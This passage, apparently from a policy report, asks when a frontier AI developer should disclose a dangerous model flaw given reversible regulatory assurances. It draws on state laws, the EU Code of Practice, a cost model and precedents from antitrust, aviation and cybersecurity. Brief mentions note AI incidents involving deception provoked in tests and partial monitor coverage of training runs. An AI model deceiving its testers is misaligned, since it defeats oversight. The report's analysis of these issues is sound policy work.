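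Illinois has the broadest provision for complying through a federal standard. A developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the entire Act, but the standard must include independent audits and incident reporting. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The emergency management agency must designate qualifying standards on its website, without having to adopt a regulation, and must update the page if one no longer qualifies.

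The Illinois Act does not expressly provide for revocation. Read literally, it ends the protection only when the developer gives it up, so a developer could argue that the protection survives the removal of a standard from the website. The agency would reply that a standard it no longer designates cannot count. The agency has the better argument, since otherwise a developer could avoid the Act forever by following a defunct federal document. A company that relied on this route would still risk its whole compliance program, and it might be warned only by a change to the website.

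*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to require companies to report, but it doesn't settle how officials should treat what they learn, and other states may pass laws with the same gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

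### Defenses in Texas, Colorado and Utah

Texas law comes closer to protecting companies that look for their own faults. The state's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits practices such as building an AI system intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation through testing, including attempts to break its own system. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework, chiefly NIST's latest generative AI profile. The attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

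Because the Texas defense refers to the latest version of the NIST document, federal officials can change what the defense requires without a vote in Texas. This would have a limited effect, since a company may instead follow another nationally or internationally recognized framework. But the defense is too narrow to help the developer with the biological weapons flaw. It applies only to violations of the Texas Act, most of which require intent, and that developer never intended its model to help anyone make a weapon.

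Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which targets discrimination by automated systems, offered a similar defense to companies that fixed a violation and followed a recognized framework. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece critical of the Act, described further efforts to repeal, delay or narrow it. Companies that spent money in 2025 to qualify for the defense could not be sure the law would ever apply in that form.

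Texas and Utah also run trial schemes in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules. In Texas a trial can last up to 36 months, and the attorney general may not punish a participant for breaking a rule waived for the trial. The state cannot waive the Act's core prohibitions. Utah's AI office negotiates an agreement with each company that can include lower fines and time to fix problems. These agreements resemble the contracts that protected the savings banks in *Winstar*, but their initial term is at most a year. The statute behind them expires in July 2027, a date legislators have already moved once, from 2025.

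Trial schemes suit a company when a specific rule, such as a medical licensing law, blocks a specific product. Frontier developers usually worry about lawsuits over harm that nobody foresaw, and a state agency cannot prevent those lawsuits by waiving a rule.

### The EU's year of leniency

The EU has given frontier developers the clearest assurance of any government. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way and can expect more questions. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety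 and security chapter.

The Commission said that in the first year, if a signatory did not fully carry out its commitments immediately, the AI Office would not consider it to have broken them or reprimand it for violating the Act. The Office would assume good faith and work with the company toward full compliance. The Commission also said it would enforce all the duties, with fines, from 2 August 2026.

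The Commission's promise is close to a no-action letter for a whole industry, and the Commission kept to its timetable. It gave up little at the time, since it had no power to fine anyone in the first year. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

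The promise matters more if the Commission investigates what a developer did in that year. A signatory that fell short could argue that it had a legitimate expectation of leniency, because the promise was fairly precise and came from the body that enforces the Act. A company that didn't sign would have no such argument. But the Commission could reply that it promised patience with companies working toward compliance, and that this signatory had not been doing so.

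Signing the Code still helps after the first year, because the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. But the Code's role lasts only until the EU adopts formal technical standards for these models. A developer that follows those standards will be presumed to comply, which is stronger protection than the Code gives. A developer that built its procedures around the Code would then have to check those procedures against the standards.

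### A federal override that expires

In the United States, Congress could displace the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. The draft would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). That would make them harder to reorganize than a center that a commerce secretary can rename. The draft would also extend the lapsed law on sharing information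 about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher version. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

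Neither proposal had become law by mid-November, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to push for heavier regulation and President Trump to be ready to veto it. In an earlier piece on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. A temporary override would replace those laws only until it expired.

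Suppose Congress passed a three-year override starting in January 2027, and a developer stopped complying with state AI laws. The override would suspend those laws without repealing them, so they would apply again in January 2030. States probably couldn't punish the developer for ignoring them in the meantime. But New York and Illinois allow a large developer to operate a frontier model only if it has a current disclosure statement on file. New York's statements last two years and Illinois's last one, so any filed before the override would have expired. The fine for operating without one is only $1,000 a day in each state, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Hiring an auditor for Illinois and updating the published framework would take longer than filing a new statement, and failure to do either could cost up to $1 million for a first violation.

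Two things would soften the change. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so they might never stop complying with the state rules. And if Congress left the federal duties in place after the override ended, officials in three states could choose to designate those duties under their laws' provisions for federal standards. The House draft's audits might then satisfy even Illinois, which would let a developer meet one set of rules instead of two.

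## When does the risk of reversal make disclosure a bad choice?

The developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model still has to decide whether to report it. The state laws neither require the report nor stop officials from using it against the company, so the developer has only an agency's informal assurance that reporting will bring no penalty. Whether that assurance is enough depends on how likely the agency is to reverse it and on what the developer risks by staying silent.

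### Comparing the two choices

Suppose a company's report to officials would reveal that it had broken a rule, perhaps because its engineers skipped a test that its published safety framework promised. If the company stays silent, officials may find out anyway and fine it. If it reports, officials will fine it only if the assurance fails. But the report could help someone who sues the company, since an agency's assurance doesn't bind private litigants. Reporting also brings some benefit, such as help fixing the flaw.

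A company that cares only about its expected costs should disclose when

rF + qL < pF + b

The left side is the expected cost of disclosing. The right side is the expected cost of staying silent, plus the benefit the company would give up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Penalty for the conduct | 100 |
| r | Chance that the assurance fails and officials punish the disclosed conduct | Worked out below |
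| p | Chance that officials find out anyway and punish it | 10% |
| qL | Private liability that the assurance doesn't cover (L), times the added chance of it from disclosing (q) | 2 |
| b | Benefit of disclosing | 3 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer. They make the right side 13 and the left side 100r + 2, so the developer should disclose if r is under 11%. Disclosure can be the better choice even if the assurance might be reversed, because silence is risky too.

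A company that officials would almost certainly never catch needs much firmer protection. With p at zero, the developer should disclose only if r is under 1%. According to *Tastes Great! More Polluting!*, an article in Reason magazine, the brewer Coors was in roughly this position in the 1990s. The EPA thought brewing caused very little air pollution. Coors spent $1.5 million on an 18-month audit, found the true figure was about 17 times higher, and told Colorado's health department. The department fined it more than $1 million, later cut to $237,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) note in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that cases like this led companies to call for protection when reporting their own audit findings.

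### How the risk builds up over time

An assurance has to last for as long as officials could still act on the report. If the chance of a reversal is h each year, the chance that the assurance survives T years is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of a reversal in that time is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If s is the chance that a reversal reaches back to past conduct, then

r = s(1 − (1 − h)^T)

Federal agencies usually have five years to seek a civil fine, so the table sets T at five.

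| Yearly chance of reversal (h) | Chance it reaches past conduct (s) | Resulting r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 9.6% | Disclose |
| 3% | 100% | 14.1% | Stay silent |
| 3% | 20% | 2.8% | Disclose |
| 10% | 100% | 41.0% | Stay silent |
| 10% | 20% | 8.2% | Disclose |
| 20% | 20% | 13.4% | Stay silent |

If every reversal is retroactive, disclosure becomes the worse choice when the yearly risk of reversal exceeds about 2.3%. At a 2% yearly risk, the developer should disclose if officials have five years to act but not if they have six. If only one reversal in five is retroactive, the threshold rises to about 15%.

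An individual letter on a settled technical subject, with an estimated reversal risk of at most 0.5% a year, passes the test easily even if every reversal is retroactive. A contested policy, with an estimated risk of 5% to 30%, fails if every reversal is retroactive but may pass if few are. Agencies in finance, drugs and telecoms seldom punished past conduct after a reversal, which suggests that s, the share of reversals that are retroactive, is low. But a cautious developer would set s higher than the record of fines implies, because an agency could also use an old report to oppose the company's next release.

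### Why a small, certain fine can beat a promise of none

Leniency can make sense for the agency as well as the company. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two advantages of letting people report their own violations. The agency saves the cost of catching them, and they face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. The agency can still fine people who report. Someone with a 10% chance of a fine of 100 loses 10 on average, so a fine slightly below 10 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Because the expected penalty barely falls, this hardly weakens the incentive to obey the law.

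An assurance that the agency might withdraw makes the penalty for disclosure uncertain again. In the worked example, the developer should accept a guaranteed fine of up to 11 but turn down a promise of no fine if it has a 14.1% chance of failing. A company that dislikes large gambles would accept an even higher guaranteed fine. A regulator that doubts its successors would honor full immunity might therefore get more reports by offering a modest fine that those successors would be willing to leave in place.

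### Why a later government breaks the promise

An agency can promise leniency sincerely and still go back on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, using the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the best policy. People can predict this, so they build. Similarly, once an invention is patented, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less.

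An agency that wants safety reports faces a similar temptation. Before a company reports, the agency does best by promising leniency. Afterwards, it keeps the information even if it breaks the promise, and a fine might deter other companies or satisfy an angry public. The main drawback of breaking the promise is that companies will trust the next one less. Kydland and Prescott point out that nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to report has to guess what officials will want in 2029, when the agency will already have the report.

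h and s therefore depend partly on what the company reports. The more alarming the flaw, the more officials will want to act on it, so an assurance is probably least reliable for the reports governments need most.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules that are slow to change, for example with a two-year delay before new rules take effect. For a company that has already reported a flaw, the delay would matter less than whether the old protection still covered its report under the new rule.

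### Past events and continuing cooperation

A reversal that affects only later conduct does little to deter a company from reporting something that has already happened. It mainly discourages companies from spending money on cooperation and from continuing to cooperate.

Suppose that joining a government testing program costs a developer 10 at the start and brings a benefit of 3 a year for five years. If the arrangement lasts all five years, the developer comes out 5 ahead. But if the government might end it in any year, the developer could lose that year's benefit and all later ones. The expected benefits fall to about 11 if the yearly risk is 10%, and to about 9.5 if it is 15%. Joining is therefore worthwhile at 10% but not at 15%, even though the developer faces no punishment in either case. With these numbers, it can tolerate a far higher risk of reversal than a developer that reports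 a past violation under an assurance officials could reverse retroactively.

Part of the difference is that a company can leave a program when the terms get worse, but it cannot take back a report. In 2019 the FDA ended a reporting exemption for some types of medical device and released 6 million reports of problems that had not been public. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. This is only weak evidence that losing secrecy deters companies, because they mostly reacted to what they learned about competitors' products. But the release shows that an agency can change who sees old reports long after it receives them.

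Continued cooperation can also hurt a company even if the agency breaks no promise. A firm that performs well shows the regulator what is possible, and the regulator may then demand more, which economists call the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study firms that hold back to avoid tougher targets when a planner cannot commit to how it will revise them. Fiocco and Strausz (2014) trace the problem to regulators' inability to promise that they won't use what they learn about a firm's costs against it. Similarly, if a developer shows officials that it can run an expensive safety test in two weeks, they may require the test before every release.

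### Lawsuits and rivals

Private liability can rule out disclosure no matter how firm the assurance is. If qL were 14 instead of 2, the developer should stay silent even if the agency could never reverse its position, because the benefit of disclosing and the avoided risk of a fine total only 13. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, argues that insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that companies bury findings that could become evidence of negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance and claims there is no reason for AI to be different. However, q could be negative if the agency's help allowed the company to fix a flaw before it hurt anyone.

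The benefit of disclosing can also be negative, because a warning about what a model can do may reveal to rivals how advanced it is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a danger. If the lab warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. In the model, labs with the biggest leads have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

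If this kind of loss lowered b from 3 to −2 in the worked example, the developer should disclose only if r were below 6%. A 2% yearly risk of retroactive reversal would then be too high.

There is little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding points out that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

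Confidential reporting reduces the problem. In the same example, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8% when labs can also report privately to defenders, partly because the more advanced labs can use the private channel. Secrecy is therefore a benefit that an agency can offer developers besides leniency, and they would lose it if a later administration published the reports. Ding also finds that if rewards for public warnings, which can include safe harbors, are too generous, rivals speed up so often that the overall risk of an accident rises.

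### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats each report as a single event, but the few frontier developers deal with the same agencies repeatedly, which gives officials a reason to keep their word. An agency that discovers a developer hid one flaw may also doubt what it says about its next model. Both effects make disclosure more attractive than the formula suggests. They are weaker when the officials expect to leave soon, or when punishment is decided by another body, such as a state attorney general, that doesn't depend on voluntary reports.

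A developer that finds a flaw also can't be sure of keeping it secret. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how a disgruntled employee may report a violation, a loyal one may have to testify about it, and someone may send internal documents to the regulator anonymously. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an office that received tips and rewarded or protected the people who sent them could uncover violations of AI rules. If such an office doubled p to 20%, the developer should disclose whenever r was under 21%, and could accept a yearly risk of retroactive reversal of about 4.6% instead of 2.3%.

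But a company that worries about leaks may also look for fewer flaws. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves this out because the people in it already know what they have done wrong, while a developer learns about most dangerous flaws only by testing for them. If an assurance is weak, the government could therefore miss some reports because the developer never ran the tests.

A legal duty to report makes silence riskier, since hiding an incident becomes a violation in itself, but it helps only with the events it covers. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study that applies criminology to recent AI incidents, concludes that nearly all of those it examined appear to fall outside California's reporting duty. One reason is that the law excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. The EU has a broader duty, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without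 undue delay. Even under a broad duty, the developer keeps the records and decides how to label the incident and when to disclose it. Those records can also be incomplete, since OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it reported.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests combining mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by the people and companies that use their models, and adds that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives. A duty to report can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that firms gather more information about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. The paper assumes that firms aren't liable for the harm their products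 cause, which is not true of AI developers. Still, a developer that must report every dangerous answer it finds has a reason to test for them less, unless outside auditors, like those Illinois will require, check how thoroughly it tested.

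## What happened to voluntary reporting elsewhere when protection became firmer or weaker?

The disclosure model predicts that companies report more when they trust a promise of protection, but its numbers are illustrative. There are real numbers from price-fixing, aviation and cybersecurity, where the US or another government promised to protect people who report problems, and later strengthened the promise, tried to take it back or let it lapse. Reports rose sharply after protection became firmer. The effect of weaker protection is much harder to judge, partly because hardly anyone counted the reports.

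### Leniency for price-fixers

A cartel is a group of rival companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. This is a crime in the United States, and prosecutors struggle to detect it because most of the people who know about a cartel belong to it. In 1978 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division began offering leniency to companies that confessed. The department's *Corporate Leniency Policy* defines leniency as not charging a company criminally for the conduct it reports.

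The leniency offer attracted about one application a year. In *Policy Innovations, Political Preferences, and Cartel Prosecutions*, Ghosal and Sokol (2015) attribute this to prosecutors' discretion to refuse leniency even to a company that had met every requirement.

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division revised its corporate leniency policy in August 1993. *Status Report* (Hammond 2002) lists three changes. Leniency became automatic for the first qualifying company if no investigation had begun, and was sometimes available after one had. The Division also promised not to prosecute directors, officers and employees who cooperated. By March 2002 the Division was receiving more than one leniency application a month, at least twelve times the rate before the revision.

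Antitrust lawyers were skeptical of the new policy at first, with some reason. The Division had announced it together with the withdrawal of its 1985 guidelines on vertical restraints, such as limits that manufacturers place on their dealers (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes*, 1993). The Division won the lawyers over by applying the policy consistently.

### Certainty, rewards and fines

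Applications rose at least twelvefold, but the promise had become more generous as well as more certain. Executives who decide whether a company confesses may themselves face prison, so protecting them probably mattered a lot. Companies already under investigation also became eligible to apply, and Hammond's figures do not separate them from other applicants.

Rising fines also make it harder to isolate the effect of firmer protection. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, but in Ghosal and Sokol's data, actual penalties stayed fairly flat until the mid-1990s and then climbed. A separate law also let courts exceed the maximum. In the vitamin cartel, the company that came forward paid no criminal fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF $225 million. A company that read about those fines had a much stronger reason to confess than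 one in 1990, whatever it thought of the Division's promise.

Automatic leniency also made staying silent riskier. Only one company per cartel could get it, so each member had to worry that another would confess first. Hammond reports that some companies approached the Division less than one business day after a rival had secured leniency. In the disclosure model, the 1993 policy lowered r, the chance of punishment after reporting, and raised p, the chance of punishment after staying silent.

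Europe provides a better test of whether the certainty of protection affects reporting. Under its 1996 program, the European Commission decided how much to reduce the first applicant's fine. From 2002 it guaranteed full immunity to the first company that met its conditions. The Commission fines companies, not their staff, so protection for executives cannot explain any difference between the 1996 and 2002 programs.

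*The Effectiveness of the Dutch Leniency Program* (Frisch, 2016), a master's thesis, reviews research on the 1996 and 2002 leniency programs for cartels. One study of 61 cartels found no evidence that the 1996 program, under which leniency was discretionary, deterred cartels or broke them up. It also found that investigations finished about a year and a half sooner, so even discretionary leniency produced useful information. A later study, mainly of the 2002 program, found that it did deter cartels and break them up.

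Frisch thinks the guarantee probably had the biggest impact. That is plausible, but in 2002 the Commission also reduced the discounts for later applicants, which gave companies another reason to hurry. The studies also used different methods and covered different years. Certainty probably mattered, but nobody has isolated how much.

### How Miller looked for cartels nobody had found

Applications show that companies used the program, but they don't show whether it exposed or prevented more cartels. Researchers cannot count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model that requires data only on discovered ones.

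Suppose 100 cartels are operating, ten new ones form each year, and prosecutors catch 10% a year. They catch ten a year, so the total stays at 100. If leniency raises the detection rate to 15%, prosecutors catch 15 in the first year. Because they are now catching cartels faster than new ones form, the total shrinks to about 67 and discoveries return to ten a year. If discoveries instead settle at six a year, only about six cartels a year can be forming (ignoring those that collapse by themselves). A jump in discoveries therefore suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests deterrence.

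Miller applied this model to 342 cartels that the Justice Department charged between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries rose significantly right after the 1993 revision and later fell below their earlier level, as the model predicts for a program that both detects and deters cartels. He controlled for economic growth and the Antitrust Division's budget, and checked whether another date fit the data better.

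The study's weakness is that it follows one country over time, so any other change in prosecutors' work after 1993 could produce the same pattern. Prosecutions fell from about 60 a year under President Reagan to between 25 and 30 under George W. Bush, and Ghosal and Sokol lean toward the explanation that prosecutors moved from small local cartels to large multinational ones. In Miller's model, that shift would look like deterrence.

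In *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), Levenstein and Suslow collected data on 524 cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and had enough information to analyze 247 of them statistically. The 1993 revision was not associated with a significant change in how quickly cartels broke up. Fewer new cartels seem to have formed afterwards. That fall was not statistically significant, though the paper's conclusion treats it as evidence of deterrence. One explanation they offer is that leniency brought in so many big international cases that prosecutors had less time to look for local ones.

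There is good evidence that companies confessed more after 1993, and much weaker evidence that they fixed prices less. An agency that wants safety reports should care mainly about the effect on confessions.

According to JD Supra, fines and self-reporting had been falling for several years by April 2022, when the Justice Department's Antitrust Division revised its leniency policy again. The first company to report was still nearly certain to receive amnesty. A firm promise of immunity seems to attract fewer reports when companies have less to fear from staying silent.

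### Stolt-Nielsen

The Justice Department has publicly tried to revoke leniency once, from Stolt-Nielsen, a London-based shipping group whose tankers carry chemicals and other liquids. Its former general counsel sued it, saying that he had discovered price-fixing and had to resign when it continued. The Wall Street Journal reported his suit, and Stolt-Nielsen applied for leniency in January 2003.

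In Vascott's *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*, the official who wrote the 2002 status report gives the Division's side. The policy required companies to take prompt and effective action to leave a cartel once they discovered it. Stolt-Nielsen's lawyers said the company had done so, and the Division gave it a letter that would be void if this was false. Within about a month of the signing, an employee of another cartel member said that Stolt-Nielsen had stayed in the cartel. A Stolt-Nielsen witness then changed his story and agreed. By the time the Division revoked the letter in 2004, six participants had said the same.

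A judge at first barred prosecutors from charging the company. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2006, holding that Stolt-Nielsen could use its agreement as a defense only after an indictment. Prosecutors indicted it that September. The trial judge dismissed the charges in 2007 (Kauffman, 2007, *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al*). He accepted that the general counsel had discovered the cartel but did not believe the testimony that Stolt-Nielsen had stayed in it. The Department therefore had not proved a serious breach of the agreement, as May (2007) explains. In December 2007, it announced that it would not appeal.

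Stolt-Nielsen kept its protection because a court treated the letter as an agreement that the government had to honor, but that protection was in doubt for almost five years. The company's information had helped prosecutors convict others and win $67 million in fines, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group.

The group warned that an appeal would make companies reluctant to cooperate. The Department did not appeal, so that prediction went untested. The Division has not published yearly application figures that would show whether the revocation itself deterred companies from applying. The decline described on JD Supra is too vaguely dated, and has too many other possible causes, to count as evidence.

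There are reasons to expect a small effect. Hammond told Vascott that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the Division had tried to remove from the program since 1978, and that it came forward only after a newspaper had exposed the cartel. Honest companies could reasonably think their own cases were different. The Division also kept granting conditional protection early, before investigations ended. It reworded its model letters because the judges had read ambiguities against the government. The Department of Justice said the new wording clarified the program without changing it.

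### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation regulators want reports of honest mistakes, so their programs are closer in purpose to AI safety reporting. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

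The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA staff remove everything that identifies the people involved and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name. They pass on reports of crimes and accidents, but an FAA regulation bars the agency from using any other reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years.

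NASA's program received about 400 reports a month in its early years and has recently received more than 100,000 a year. Much of that growth must have causes other than the program's protections, such as more flights, electronic forms, and airlines forwarding reports from their own programs. But the program has lasted 50 years, through many changes of administration. Its database contains no names, so a new FAA administrator could not use it to find people to punish for old mistakes.

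Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. That year parliament made reports confidential and barred penalties for people who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to drugs or alcohol. Danish air traffic control received about 15 reports the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

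This jump in reports is the largest in any of these cases, and it came too fast for traffic growth to explain. But the law also made reporting compulsory, and controllers began to report minor events they had previously ignored. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only about threefold, which is probably a better guide to the effect of protection, though the legal duty may account for part of that rise.

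U.S. airlines are an example of weakening protection. At many of them, a manager, a union representative and an FAA official jointly review employees' reports, and the FAA normally takes no enforcement action over the ones they accept. In October 2008 American Airlines' program for pilots, which dated from 1994, lapsed because the company and the union could not agree on protection from company discipline. Programs at Delta and its subsidiary Comair had also stopped during labor disputes. The airlines later revived the programs.

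The FAA had not withdrawn its promise in any of these disputes. Pilots stopped taking part because they did not trust their employers. They could still report to NASA, and no published count shows how much information the airlines lost.

### The cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared signs of cyberattacks with the government or each other. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists protection from liability and antitrust claims, an exemption from public records requests, and limits on how regulators could use the information. The three state AI laws don't limit how regulators can use the information they receive.

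The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they shared information. The Act has since lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

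Officials predicted that companies would share less information. The Cipher Brief reported that Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said his staff's work would be much harder if they could not assure companies that sharing carried no regulatory or legal risk.

Accounts differ on how much information sharing changed after CISA, the US cyber information-sharing law, expired. CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* says threat indicators shared through formal channels fell by over 70%, but it is an opinion piece by a security company executive who cites "preliminary data" from unnamed groups. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the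 uncertainty might have stopped new organizations from starting to share.

Both men could be right, because they were describing different channels and times. Daniel's members already had a working arrangement with each other and spoke a year after the first lapse, when Congress had restored the law. The 70% figure covers a few weeks when the federal government was shut down, so agencies may have been less able to receive or send anything. Federal sharing also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to legal protection. The American Security Project, a think tank, notes that one of the government's automated channels shrank by 96% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force, because a key agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

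The lapses also affected only information shared after the Act expired, because the Act continues to protect what companies shared before then. They therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if officials could use old reports against the companies that made them.

Congress still has not agreed on a long-term renewal of the law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a ban on government pressure over online speech. One of the bills before the Senate would retroactively cover sharing during the first lapse, but companies that kept sharing in October 2025 do not yet know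 whether Congress will protect them.

### Which cases carry the most weight?

The table runs from the strongest evidence that protection affects reporting to the weakest.

| Case | What changed | Reporting before and after | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust leniency, 1993 | Immunity became automatic for the first company | About one application a year, then more than 12 | Protection for executives; higher fines |
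| Danish air traffic control, 2001 | Confidentiality and freedom from penalties | About 15 reports a year, then over 900 | Reporting became compulsory |
| European antitrust leniency, 2002 | Guaranteed immunity for the first company | No comparable count; cartels seem to have broken up sooner | Smaller discounts for later applicants |
| NASA's aviation reports, 1976 | An agency with no power to punish collects reports | About 400 a month, now over 100,000 a year | More flights; easier filing |
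| US cybersecurity law, 2025 | Protection lapsed | Estimates from little change to a 70% fall | Government shutdown |
| US airline programs, 2006 to 2009 | Protection from employers lapsed | Some programs stopped; reports lost unknown | Wider labor disputes |
| Stolt-Nielsen, 2004 to 2007 | Prosecutors revoked leniency and lost in court | No figures | Not applicable |

Antitrust ranks above Denmark in the table, despite a smaller increase in reporting, because the increase lasted for years and Europe's experience was similar. All the cases of weakening protection are in the bottom half. It is unclear from the record whether reporting responds slowly when protection weakens or whether it fell and nobody measured the drop.

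### Are AI developers like pilots or price-fixers?

Like a cartel member, a frontier developer is a large company with good lawyers, knows far more than officials do, and could have its report used as evidence against it. But antitrust leniency was so effective because cartel members could report each other and faced large penalties, and both conditions are mostly missing for AI developers. A developer that finds a flaw in its own unreleased model may be the only company that knows about it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 1/500 of what Hoffmann-La Roche paid, so immunity from it would be worth little to a company with billions in revenue.

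Developers probably worry more about private lawsuits, and the antitrust precedent is more useful there. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division could not limit what customers claimed from a company that had confessed. Congress limited those claims in 2004 by letting leniency recipients avoid triple damages if they helped the plaintiffs.

The aim of AI reporting is closer to aviation's, since the point of both is to learn from a mistake before it kills someone. But removing names would protect an AI developer much less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if a report describes a very capable unreleased model, officials could guess which of five or six companies had built it.

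Individual engineers at those companies are more like pilots. There are thousands of them, they see small failures long before management writes a report, and a confidential channel might conceal their identities reasonably well. They would also need protection from their employers, as the pilots at American Airlines did.

Cybersecurity is the closest match for what AI developers would share, which is technical detail about weaknesses and attacks. If Daniel's impression is right, companies that already share information mostly continue when protection becomes uncertain, while newcomers hesitate. Firm protection might not keep all of them, since Upstart gave up its no-action letter while it was still in force. Daniel also thinks the 2015 definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, though he wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies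 a model by training another on its answers. To the extent that he is right, a statute limits how regulators use some of AI developers' reports, but that limit expires on 11 December.

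## Have AI developers shared less because assurances can be withdrawn?

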